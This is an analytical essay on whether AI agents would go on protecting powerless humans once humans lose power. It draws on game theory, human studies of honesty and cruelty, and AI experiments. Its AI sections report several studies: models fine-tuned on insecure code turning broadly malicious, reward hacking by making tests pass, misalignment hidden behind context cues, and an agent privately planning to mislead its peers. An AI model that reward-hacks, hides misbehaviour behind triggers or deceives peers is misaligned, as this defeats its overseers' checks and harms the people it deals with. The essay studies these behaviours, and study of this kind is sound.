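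The table also shows that the first norm is fragile. Every agent would earn twice as much if they all switched to the second, and they stay with the first only because an agent that switches alone loses its standing. The norm would therefore not survive a joint decision to drop it. The precedent argument also depends on agents being unable to act together.

A few kind agents also cannot simply substitute for a shared norm. In an example Basu calls Greta's Dilemma, one person's concern for a helpless bystander leaves the bystander worse off. Player 1 chooses between farming and making bricks, which pollutes more. Player 2 chooses between dairy farming and coal mining, and coal pays her slightly better only if player 1 farms. When both care only about money, player 1 makes bricks, player 2 keeps cows, and future generations get a payoff of 4. If player 1 starts to value future generations'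 welfare as much as his own, he farms whatever player 2 does. She then switches to coal, and future generations get 2. This result requires a particular set of payoffs, and in many other cases a kind agent would do some good, but an agent's kindness can change what is profitable for its less kind peers.

### When shunning an offender is costly

In the simplified version, peers lose nothing by shunning an offender, and they even keep what they would have given up to help it. This is unrealistic if the agents trade, because B has to give up its gains from dealing with A. The Provider-Recipient game has the same problem, because an active recipient who rejects a guilty provider's offer loses its own share of the good. In Eriksson's description, a member becomes guilty only by making an unfair offer, so nobody would punish a recipient for accepting a guilty provider's offer.

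The usual fix is to make dealing with an offender an offence too. With h = 2, an agent in good standing can expect to earn 18 from future rounds. B would lose this by dealing with A, but it would then also skip its other duties and save 3 this round, so it refuses any single deal with A worth less than 15. This deterrent works only if other agents can see whom B deals with, and if some of them will give up some of their own payoff to shun B, and then to shun agents that don't shun B.

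Without such a rule, some peers will go on dealing with A. Suppose A robs humans but keeps helping these peers, and earns k a round from them. Sparing humans is then worthwhile only if h is at most d(b − c − k). If half of A's peers still deal with it, k is 2 and h can be at most 1.8; if three quarters do, h can be at most 0.9. A norm that only some agents enforce therefore protects humans only from the less profitable kinds of mistreatment.

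### Whether agents could, and whether they would

Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that rules of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. The Provider-Recipient game refutes this, since a single counterexample is enough. The second is that such rules don't guarantee protection. He agrees, and thinks defenders of the theory must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. The third is that protection is improbable, which no example can refute. He treats this as a question for research into what makes including the vulnerable more or less likely.

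The third complaint matters most for AI agents. A few lines of algebra in the simplified version refute the first, and nobody expects agents to offer humans a guarantee. The woman with the solar farm needs to know which norm the agents are likely to have.

Eriksson's criticism on that point is strong. She accepts that Vanderschraaf has shown that self-interested people could share with the vulnerable, but not that they would. They benefit from a rule that covers anyone who is temporarily unable to provide, because that will sometimes be them. They would benefit more if the rule left out everybody who can never provide, since the same goods would then go to fewer people. If those people are easy to identify, the others seem to have little reason to include them, let alone to punish anyone for leaving them out.

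Her point is easy to check in Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, which Vanderschraaf's game builds on. It models a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers held a collection for any colleague too ill to work. Suppose a group has ten members, and one of them, chosen at random, falls ill each round. Every healthy member who can contribute pays 1, and each contribution is worth 3 to the patient. Some members fall ill as often as the others but can never contribute.

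| Members who can never contribute | Able member's average payoff if the rule includes them | If the rule excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

With up to five members who can't contribute, the able members do better under the inclusive rule than with no collection at all, but they always do even better under the exclusive rule. When only one member in ten can't contribute, the difference between the two rules is just 0.1 a round. For AI agents, the equivalent figure is what they would give up to include humans, compared with what they gain from one another. That figure would shrink as the agents grew richer, but they would still need a reason to accept it.

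Eriksson considers several ways of showing that the vulnerable do contribute. They may be good at things that others overlook, or give love and care to those who provide for them. Some philosophers suggest that they contribute by keeping the law. Eriksson answers that others would reward people for keeping the law only if those people could do real damage by breaking it. In the hard case, humans couldn't. Another proposal is that the vulnerable have standing because some provider loves them, but that would protect only those whom someone loves. Some AI agents might likewise be attached to particular people, perhaps those they had long worked for, and insist that their peers respect them. Humans without such an agent would have nobody to insist on their behalf.

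She also objects that, to reach his result, Vanderschraaf replaces the requirement to contribute with a requirement to contribute if one can, which she sees as a moral assumption with no basis in self-interest. He had criticised Gauthier for a similar move, putting property rights into the starting point of a theory that was supposed to derive them. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, also worries that Vanderschraaf steps outside mutual advantage while accusing others of doing so. If they are right, the game shows what agents would do once they accepted that humans count, but not why they would accept it.

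Sugden agrees that the result isn't mutual advantage. Two farmers who need each other's help at harvest might tacitly agree to give it, but a person who can give aid and one who can't would make no such agreement. He still thinks the inclusive rule can be a convention, since each member would want to follow it if the rest did, and that a society could easily come to adopt it. He objects that Vanderschraaf overlooks how much of morality Hume placed outside justice. For Hume, people have duties of humanity that come from sympathy, and Sugden thinks Hume considered a father's duty to his children as strict as a debt. So these duties still protect the vulnerable when a theory of justice leaves them out.

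He describes two ways a rule that began without the vulnerable might come to cover them. The first is humanity. People who have set up a scheme that insures them all would find it cruel to shut out those who can't contribute. The second is that, as Hume observed, a general rule extends beyond the cases it arose from. It is a small step from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can". Once the wider rule is in place, self-interest is enough to maintain it.

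Only the second way is available to agents that feel no sympathy, and it is less dependable for them than for people. People extend rules partly because they reason by resemblance and don't calculate what each extension will require of them. An agent that did calculate would notice that the narrower rule required less. Whether AI agents would extend a rule out of habit probably depends on their training.

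### What could favour one norm

If both norms are stable, the one that most agents already follow has a large advantage. Suppose a share x of the agents count the treatment of humans and the rest don't. The first group refuses to help peers that rob humans. By the second group's norm, those peers have done nothing wrong, so it stops helping the agents that refused them. Agents end up cooperating only within their own group. With the earlier figures, an agent in the first group earns 4x − h a round and one in the second earns 4(1 − x), so the first does better only when x exceeds 1/2 + h/8. That threshold is 75% when h is 2 and 55% when h is 0.4.

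Humans have some influence over what the agents' shared norm counts, because they are writing the first rules that AI agents follow when dealing with one another. Most current AI systems also treat humans fairly well. Even if they do so only because they depend on humans, this could give a norm that protects humans a head start.

The head start has to consist of agents prepared to shun offenders, but no agent needs to shun anyone as long as humans do the punishing. An agent that ignores how its partners treat humans earns as much as one that checks, or slightly more if checking takes any resources. By the time humans lost their power, nearly every agent might be treating them well, though hardly any might be willing to drop a partner that stopped. Nobody would discover this until the first large theft went unpunished. If humans want the norm to outlast their power, agents probably need some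 practice in enforcing it while humans can still step in.

Errors put the norm that protects humans at a disadvantage because it gives agents more ways to lose their standing by mistake. If the records have a 5% chance each round of wrongly showing that an agent harmed a human, and the loss of standing is permanent, an agent becomes an outcast after 20 rounds on average. With h = 2, its expected total falls from 20 to about 14, while agents that ignore humans still earn 40.

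Sugden's Mutual Aid Game has a more forgiving rule, under which an offender regains its standing by making one contribution that the rule requires. An agent that cheats saves h + c in one round and loses b in the next, so good behaviour still requires that h + c be at most db. An innocent agent with a mistaken record now loses only one round of help. But forgiveness makes a single large theft more tempting. An agent whose standing is worth 18 wouldn't give it up for a farm worth 10. If it can regain its standing in one round, it loses only 4.5 by stealing the farm, so it will steal it.

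How clear the boundary is matters because agents can exclude humans only if they can tell whom to exclude. Eriksson suggests that people may have evolved to share with the vulnerable because it wasn't worth the effort to distinguish the permanently disabled from those who would recover or could contribute in some other way. Van Schoelandt notes that hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep, though sleepers are temporarily helpless.

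A similar uncertainty could protect humans even under a norm that ignores them. Suppose A keeps meeting parties that look powerless, and gives up 2 a round by sparing them. Some of them are actually peers, and if A robs a peer, it loses its standing and the future payoffs worth 18 that come with it. A does better by sparing all of them if more than one in nine is a peer.

But agents will seldom mistake a human for a peer. They would find it much harder to tell an idle agent from a permanently obsolete one, which gives them a further reason to draw the line between AI agents and humans. In 2011 Vanderschraaf worried that justice without the Contribution Requirement might extend too far, to embryos and some nonhuman animals. But in *Strategic Justice* he argues that a community is likely to limit membership to humans, because that boundary stands out. In a community of AI agents, the same boundary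 would exclude humans.

Ownership might be easier to blur than species. A can tell that the woman is human, but may not be able to tell who else would lose if it took her farm's output. If she holds the farm through a company in which B and a hundred other agents own shares, A can't take all of the output without robbing its peers, though it might look for a way to take only her part.

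## Does treatment of the weak predict treatment of equals?

Of the four views, only the character-signal view requires agents who mistreat the weak to be more likely to mistreat their equals. If B feared a precedent, or followed a norm that counted the treatment of humans, it would hold the robbery of the solar farm against A even if A had never cheated a peer. But an observer that only wants a reliable partner should ignore the robbery unless it helps predict A's conduct under the contract. Whether it does is an empirical question, and psychologists, economists and AI researchers have some evidence on it.

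Researchers often express such a link as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. Suppose half of all agents are trustworthy with peers and half treat humans well. A correlation of 0.2 then means that 60% of trustworthy agents and 40% of exploitative ones treat humans well, so good treatment is only 1.5 times as likely from a trustworthy agent as from an exploitative one. If a trustworthy partner is worth +1 and an exploitative one −1, seeing how an agent treats humans should change an observer's decision only if between 40% and 60% of agents are trustworthy. The correlation was 0.7 in the signalling example, where trustworthy agents treated humans well 80% of the time and exploitative ones 10%.

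### Honesty from one situation to the next

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Their 1928 book, *Studies in Deceit*, became famous for showing that a child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another, with a correlation of about 0.2. Some psychologists concluded that conduct depends mostly on circumstances, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman later argued that belief in moral character had no empirical support.

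It's hard to judge anyone's character from a single act, though, and an observer with access to the grid's records could look at hundreds. If any two of a person's acts correlate at r, then the average of k acts and the average of k others correlate at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.2 and k is 10, the averages correlate at 2/2.8, or about 0.71. So a low correlation between single acts is compatible with a stable character that is visible only across many acts.

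This helps the character-signal view only if A's acts towards humans resemble its acts towards peers as much as its acts towards humans resemble one another. Suppose two acts towards humans correlate at 0.5, as do two acts towards peers, but an act towards a human and an act towards a peer correlate at only 0.1. The averages of ten acts of each kind then correlate at 10 × 0.1/(1 + 9 × 0.5), about 0.18, and adding more acts cannot raise this above 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. B could use a longer record to estimate more precisely how A treats humans, but would learn hardly anything more about how A will treat B.

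Later experiments found more consistency than Harman allowed. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) reports positive correlations between people's cooperation in different economic games, among more than 7,000 subjects in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, the same subjects faced ten situations that tested, among other things, generosity, trustworthiness and willingness to free-ride, and they tended to behave consistently. In these games, subjects interacted with people much like themselves.

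The dictator game comes closer to the question, because one player divides a sum of money and the other can only accept. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* compares people's divisions with their scores on personality questionnaires. A measure of honesty and humility correlated with giving at between 0.12 and 0.26, about the same as Hartshorne and May's figure. But this correlation is between a questionnaire and an act, so it doesn't show that people who give to the powerless deal more honestly with their equals.

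### Cruelty to animals

The old form of the thesis is about animals. According to *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, the first record of a connection between how people treat animals and how they treat one another dates to the 13th century. In the best-known version, Immanuel Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people.

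Kant claims that cruelty changes the person who commits it. Cruelty might instead be a symptom of a temperament that also produces violence against people. B has no reason to care which is true, since cruelty would be informative either way. The difference matters more to A, because if Kant is right, an agent that got used to robbing humans might become a worse partner without meaning to.

Most researchers now see animal cruelty as a symptom of broader antisocial behaviour rather than a step towards violence against people. Gullone (2011), in *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework*, argues that theories of human aggression already cover animal abuse, so it needs no separate explanation. Even *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024), a factsheet from the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, acknowledges that people don't always start with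 animals and move on to humans. It says that most research finds animal cruelty alongside other antisocial behaviour, in no fixed order.

The best-known study comes from the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals and was published in 1999. Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 neighbours. The abusers were about five times as likely to have committed violent crimes, four times as likely to have committed property crimes, and three times as likely to have a record for drug offences or disorderly conduct. This range of offences is good evidence for a general disposition, since a person who merely enjoyed violence would have no particular reason to steal.

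The link between animal cruelty and domestic violence is of similar size. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* reports that 53% of women abused by their partners reported cruelty to their pets, compared with 13% of other women. The same review reports that 41% of men arrested for domestic violence admitted to animal cruelty as adults, compared with 1.5% of the general population. The second comparison is probably less reliable, because the two groups may have answered quite different surveys.

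Some well-known evidence is weaker than its reputation. Ascione's *Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* cites a study of nine American school shootings in which only 5 of the 11 perpetrators had histories of alleged animal abuse. The sample is very small, and the figure means little unless we know how many other boys have such a history.

A more serious problem for the character-signal view is that many of the victims were weak. Abused partners and children live with the offender and often can't hit back. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* quotes a 2009 study by Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues of the areas around slaughterhouses, where many of the offences were against people with less power, such as women and children. That study is the closest thing to a test of Kant's thesis, because slaughterhouse workers kill animals as a job and not out of cruelty. But it compares places, so it can't show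 that the workers committed the crimes. And if killing animals does harden people, they seem to harm mainly others who are weak, which B is not. The Massachusetts property crimes are more useful to B, though thieves also choose victims who are unlikely to catch them.

Cruelty to animals is also a strong sign of untrustworthiness partly because few honest people commit it. Many honest people take eggs from hens, for example, but few torture hens. If most trustworthy agents robbed humans, B could learn little from the studies about whether to trust an agent that did so.

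### Cheating at home and cheating at work

In 2015 hackers published customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people seeking affairs. The data covered 36 million accounts, including 1 million from paying users in the United States. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched the names and billing addresses of paying users with records of professional misconduct. It compared each group of offenders with people of similar age in similar jobs and places.

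| Professionals accused or guilty of misconduct | Paying users among them | Paying users in the comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.2 |
| 1,319 financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| 613 defendants in federal securities lawsuits | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8 |

The last of these differences is only weakly significant, but it becomes clearer when the comparison includes unpaid accounts. Griffin and colleagues also found that public companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer was a paying user were 5.6 percentage points more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit or have to correct their financial statements in a given year. The average risk was 5.6%, so these companies faced roughly twice that.

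Despite the ratio of 2, the correlation is weak because very few people in any group had accounts. Among the police officers, the correlation between having a paid account and misconduct was only about 0.06, and 97% of the officers with bad records had no paid account. Finding an officer's name in the data should roughly double your odds that he has a bad record, but not finding it should hardly change them. If robbing humans were as rare among AI agents, B would learn something from a robbery but almost nothing from ordinary good conduct.

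Past misconduct predicted new misconduct better than infidelity did, with previous offenders about five times as likely to offend again. But infidelity still helped predict misconduct when an adviser's professional record was clean. Among 759 pairs in which the offending adviser had no earlier misconduct, the odds of misconduct were 3.2 times as high for paying users as for others. This supports a hope behind the signalling argument, that observers can learn something from an agent's private conduct when its record with peers is clean.

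A betrayed spouse is not powerless, however, because spouses can leave, sue and tell everyone. Ashley Madison promised its users secrecy, so they resemble an agent that betrays trust when it expects nobody to notice, and B would want to know about that. Griffin and colleagues show that dishonesty in private life carries over to professional life, but not that dishonesty toward the weak carries over to dealings with the strong.

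### People who exploit machines

People also treat AI systems differently from humans. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) describes nine online experiments, led by the philosopher Jurgis Karpus, in which nearly 2,000 participants played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or an AI system. They expected the AI to cooperate as often as a human would, and took the same risk in trusting it. But they betrayed the AI much more often to win more money, and reported little guilt.

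This comparison is cleaner than those in the animal studies because participants expected equally good behavior from both kinds of partner. They thought the machine would act in good faith but didn't think they owed it the same.

Whether people cooperate less with machines than with humans depends on the setting. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* finds that exploiting machines is not universal across cultures. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against a chatbot. Letting them chat with it once beforehand raised their cooperation from 49% to 84%, no lower than with a human partner. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) had people contribute to a group that included one bot. Labelling the bot as an AI changed their contributions by less than 5% of what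 they could have given, but participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't single the bot out.

None of these experiments refutes the character-signal view, because an average gap between how people treat machines and how they treat people doesn't show whether those who are fair to machines are more likely to be fair to people. Suppose that 50 people in 100 exploit machines and 20 exploit people. If those 20 are all among the 50, someone who exploits machines has a 40% chance of exploiting people, twice the average, and someone who spares machines never does. If the two habits are unrelated, the chance is 20% for both groups. The gap between 50 and 20 is the same in either case. The experiments do show that many people who are fair to people are not fair to machines, so it is easy to imagine agents that are fair to one another but not to humans.

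### Training on one kind of harm

Kant's idea that doing harm changes the one who does it fits AI systems more closely than it fits people. Developers often fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a set of examples, and what it practises in that training partly shapes its later behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it and weren't warned about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

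One explanation is that the examples fit a malicious assistant better than an otherwise decent one that happens to write bad code, so training shifts the model's whole character. If so, AI training can produce a general disposition instead of a fine distinction, at least where the conduct is bad. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that training would take this kind of shortcut.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers found something similar in more realistic training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a task without doing it, for example by making tests pass when its code doesn't work.

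Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning makes a model much worse on some questions than on others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which ones. What a model learns from harmful examples therefore depends on what it was like beforehand, so two agents with the same bad record might generalise from it differently.

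For B, the main limitation is that Betley's model harmed users in training and was then tested with questions much like a user's. The result shows that one way of harming humans leads to others, but not that a model which learned to harm humans would also cheat an AI peer.

### Harm that appears only in one context

Dubiński and colleagues show that bad conduct can easily stay confined to one topic. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison and the others were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. The prompt "I feel bored on a fishing trip" produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, and the same remark about a road trip produced none.

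They found a much larger effect when they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

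Further training on good examples did not remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned from insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same pattern when they trained a misaligned model on human feedback. Inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, also made models pass the standard tests. But later instructions that resembled the original one could trigger the bad behaviour, even if they meant the opposite.

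In these experiments harm spread across subjects, from code to politics and medicine, but not beyond the context that the model had learned to associate with it. If "the other party is human" can mark a context as fish did, developers could accidentally produce an agent that cheats humans but not other agents. This could happen if its training included some profitable deals in which it cheated humans, among many more honest deals with other agents. Dubiński and colleagues point out that real training dilutes bad examples with good ones in roughly this way. Nobody seems to have tested this cue, but a model can tell whether it is dealing with a human at least as well as it can recognise a question about the sea.

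Today, agents may be more likely to discriminate the other way, treating humans better than they treat each other. Developers train AI systems heavily to treat humans well and have only begun to train them on dealings with one another. An agent might have learned to be honest with humans in particular. If so, B would be wrong to take its good treatment of the solar farm's owner as a sign that it would deliver the computing capacity. This is another reason the good behaviour of present systems towards humans, who can still retrain them, is weak evidence of their general character.

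### Conduct towards humans and towards AI peers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI system's treatment of powerless humans predicts its treatment of AI peers. The closest is in *Social Priors*, by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026). They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on synthetic documents about how people use AI chatbots. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. Both sets covered the same tasks and settings, so only the users' motives differed.

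The copies then played a trust game with the same rules as the one Jordan and colleagues used, and could send up to $10. Copies trained on exploitative users expected to get less back than the other copies did, whether from people, users of AI assistants or AI agents. They also sent less to people and AI users, but the difference was smaller for AI agents. The copies' distrust seemed to depend more on the type of partner than on its record. After seeing ten generous exchanges, they sent $7.3 to an ordinary person but only $3.7 to an AI user with the same record. When the record showed exploitation, they sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same history.

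So far, treatment of humans and treatment of other agents seem separate, since a bad view of humans mostly affected dealings with humans. Another of their tests suggests a link. Five agents had to make a shared resource last for twelve simulated months, and it would run out if they took too much. When one of the five was a copy trained on exploitative users, all 15 groups exhausted the resource, and in every run that agent's private notes from the first month included a plan to mislead the others. When the copy had been trained on helpful users instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full year.

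The shared resource is closer to B's problem because it tests whether an agent will exploit its peers, not just whether it trusts them. But Kumar and colleagues changed what the model had read about humans, not how it had treated them. Its training documents also described a lot of exploitation, which the model may simply have learned to imitate. The researchers repeated their experiments on a second model, OLMo, and nearly all the main results held.

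Some evidence suggests that models nobody has deliberately corrupted behave somewhat consistently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) puts language models in high-stakes versions of classic games. Models that defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma also had some tendency to defect in Chicken, where mutual defection is disastrous. The other player was the same kind of party in both games, so this result doesn't show whether models that mistreat the weak also mistreat equals.

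Language models respond differently to humans and to other AI systems. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human, though the human rate did not differ significantly from the unlabelled rate. When the participants were instead assigned to arbitrary groups called Blue and Green, models strongly resisted the other group's answers. One explanation Soffer and colleagues give is that training has taught models to defer to humans, which makes humans an exception among outsiders. The preference for AI peers mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The study also measured whose answers models adopt, which is quite different from whom they would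 rob.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) suggests that agents learn such lines from one another. Chen placed agents from fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies with arbitrary group labels, and had them share points over ten rounds. The agents favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour one another. When Chen scripted the histories, the favouritism almost vanished if the agents saw equal treatment, and reversed if they saw their own group favour the other. If this carries over to humans and AI agents, whether an agent treats the two alike may depend less on its character than on what it has seen other agents do, as the convention view would predict.

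A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could train one copy of a model to cheat only humans and another to cheat only AI agents, then see how each treated the party it had not learned to cheat. They could also measure how a large number of unmodified models treat each party.

### How strong the link is

For humans, a reasonable estimate of the correlation between two single acts in different situations is about 0.2. It is probably lower when one act is towards someone weak and of a different kind and the other is towards an equal, because nearly all the evidence is about victims who were similar to one another or all weak. The correlation rises as an observer sees more acts, but the difference in kind limits how far. Serious misconduct that most people condemn is a stronger signal. People who commit it are roughly two to five times as likely to commit other misconduct, with infidelity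 near the bottom of that range and cruelty to animals near the top.

A factor of 2 is sometimes enough to change a decision. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is trustworthy, and then learns that A has robbed the solar farm. If exploitative agents are twice as likely as trustworthy ones to do that, the chance falls to about 54%. B would still accept A if a trustworthy partner were worth +1 and an exploitative one −1. But if B stood to gain 20 from a trustworthy partner and lose 40 to an exploitative one, its expected payoff would fall from a gain of 2 to a loss of nearly 8, so it would look for another supplier. If the evidence is as strong for AI agents as it is for humans, an agent that robbed humans would probably lose its riskiest contracts, in which others pay it long before it delivers, but few of the rest.

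For AI systems, the correlation between how an agent treats humans and how it treats its peers could be well above the human figure or close to zero, depending on its training. Bad behavior spreads widely if nothing in the training distinguishes the situations where it occurred, but it can stay almost entirely within those situations if something does. For example, a model from the insecure-code experiments could look the same as a normal model on the standard questions, yet misbehave a quarter of the time when given a particular prompt.

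The link between how AI agents treat humans and how they treat each other could also change suddenly. Human character comes from millions of different upbringings, so a correlation measured in one large group of people will probably be about right for the next. But most AI agents derive from a small number of models. If one widely used model learned to treat humans and peers differently, a single release could remove the link across a large share of all agents, and observers that relied on it would not find out until some of those agents had cheated them.

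## Do observers hold harm to outsiders against the one who does it?

A loses something by robbing the solar farm only if B holds the robbery against it. B might deny A the contract even if agents that rob humans make good partners. B might also ignore the robbery when it was good evidence that A would be a bad partner, and A would then get both the contract and the farm's output. A's incentive therefore depends on what observers conclude, whether or not they are right.

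Observers do lose out when they are wrong. In the earlier population in which 70% of trustworthy agents robbed humans, an observer with no other offers gave up 0.29 on average each time it turned a robber away. Competition would slowly remove observers that made this mistake, but a mistake that seldom loses them much could last a long time.

### What people infer from cruelty

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, asked 68 undergraduates to compare two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up the girlfriend and the other beat up her cat. The students answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the man who beat his girlfriend) to 7 (definitely the man who beat the cat). On average, they judged beating the girlfriend to be the more immoral act (3.04), but rated the man who beat the cat worse on questions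 about character, such as who was more sadistic (4.47).

The students saw both men side by side, which might have encouraged them to contrast the two. In a second study, 273 adults each judged either the act or the character of just one of the men, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher meant worse. When the victim was the woman, the act scored 80 and the man's character 51. When it was the cat, the act scored 73 and his character 61.

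People might draw a strong conclusion from cat-beating just because it is rare. The students did think it was rarer, but those who thought so most strongly did not judge the cat-beater's character more harshly. With 68 students, the test could have missed a modest effect.

The cat could not report the man, sue him or leave him, so this is fairly good evidence that people judge character by how someone treats a powerless party. But the cat was also innocent, whereas the girlfriend had done something to anger the man, and participants may have reacted to that difference. Most people also already think it is wrong to hurt cats, which isn't true of every powerless party. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked about cruelty and normal human feelings, not about whether anyone would lend the man money.

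Their last study came closer to a choice of partner. Its 81 participants considered candidates for chief executive, one of whom was cheaper to hire. Participants preferred the more expensive candidate when the cheaper one asked for a marble table as a perk, but not when he asked for a cash bonus. Their inferences about his character from the request explained the difference. So people will pay more for one partner because of a small sign of bad character in another, although here the sign was of vanity and greed, and there was no powerless victim.

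In 2013 Sebastian Fehrler and Wojtek Przepiorka published a laboratory experiment in which people could donate real money to charity, whose recipients couldn't repay them, and then played a trust game. Donors were more trustworthy than others, and people who saw that someone had donated trusted that person more. But some of the extra trust seemed to be a reward for the donation or an attempt to even out what the players earned. An observer that only wants a reliable partner will stop rewarding kindness to humans once it has better evidence of reliability, while one that wants to reward kindness will do so even if kindness predicts nothing. People seem to have both motives, and nobody knows whether AI agents would want to reward kindness for its own sake.

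### When the victim is an outsider

In 2006 Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr reported an experiment with members of two small ethnic groups in Papua New Guinea. One player had 10 kina, the local currency, and could share it with a second player, who had nothing. A third player watched and could spend up to 2 of his 5 kina to punish the first player, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. The researchers varied which of the three came from the same group.

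Third players punished selfishness much more when the victim came from their own group, whichever group the selfish player came from. Selfish players also expected punishers from their own group to be lenient. Victims got little protection when they were outsiders and the selfish player and the third player shared a group, which is the case most like the solar farm.

The third player had to spend money to punish the offender and gained nothing by it, since he had no later dealings with him. B is deciding whether to trust A with a payment, so it can avoid A out of self-interest without caring about the victim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who would enforce a norm protecting outsiders than about what observers infer. It counts against the hope that agents would make sacrifices for humans' sake, but leaves open whether they would quietly prefer other suppliers.

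The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed that people discriminate like this when they treat their own group as a system of indirect reciprocity. They help insiders because they expect other insiders to help them in return, and they expect nothing from outsiders. How they treat outsiders therefore has little effect on their reputation within the group. If this is right, people should favour insiders only when the favour can count towards their reputation. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested this by dividing people into groups on trivial grounds and letting them split money. People gave more to members of their own group if the recipient would know which group the giver belonged to, but not if the recipient wouldn't know.

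Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. On average, people were 0.32 standard deviations more cooperative with insiders than with outsiders. At that gap, a random person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if group made no difference. The gap was 0.19 in games where one player divides money, and 0.42 in games where each player's payoff depends on what the others do. It was also larger when both sides knew each other's group. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu concluded that people favour insiders but don't actively try to harm outsiders.

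These results support Yamagishi, but the gap of 0.32 is modest, which is somewhat encouraging for humans. If trustworthy people treat outsiders almost as well as insiders, few of them would rob an outsider, and an observer should count the robbery as evidence against whoever did it. The gap between AI agents and humans could be much larger than the gap between groups formed in a laboratory, because agents and humans are easier to tell apart and differ in what they can offer. A public register that identifies agents would also let both sides know each other's group, and this mutual knowledge widened the gap in people.

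### Agents that judge one another by reputation

Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents use reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game, in which one agent can give something up so that another gains more. No two agents met twice, so none could return a favour, and each was told to maximise its own long-term payoff. When agents could not share information, those built on six of the eight models never helped.

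Zhu and colleagues then let each recipient post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones. Average rates of helping rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. They also proved that helping can be stable when h + c ≤ db, the condition from the simplified version of the convention view, with nothing spent on humans. As in that version, it is also stable for nobody ever to help.

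When the researchers added an agent that always refused to help and never posted, the others helped it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. In another test, two agents refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars.

So language-model agents can hold an agent's treatment of a third party against it. But every victim in these games was another agent that would soon be a donor itself, and that reported the offence in a message all the others read. The woman with the solar farm will never be in a position to help B. Even if she can post a message, the experiment doesn't show that agents would treat it like one from another agent.

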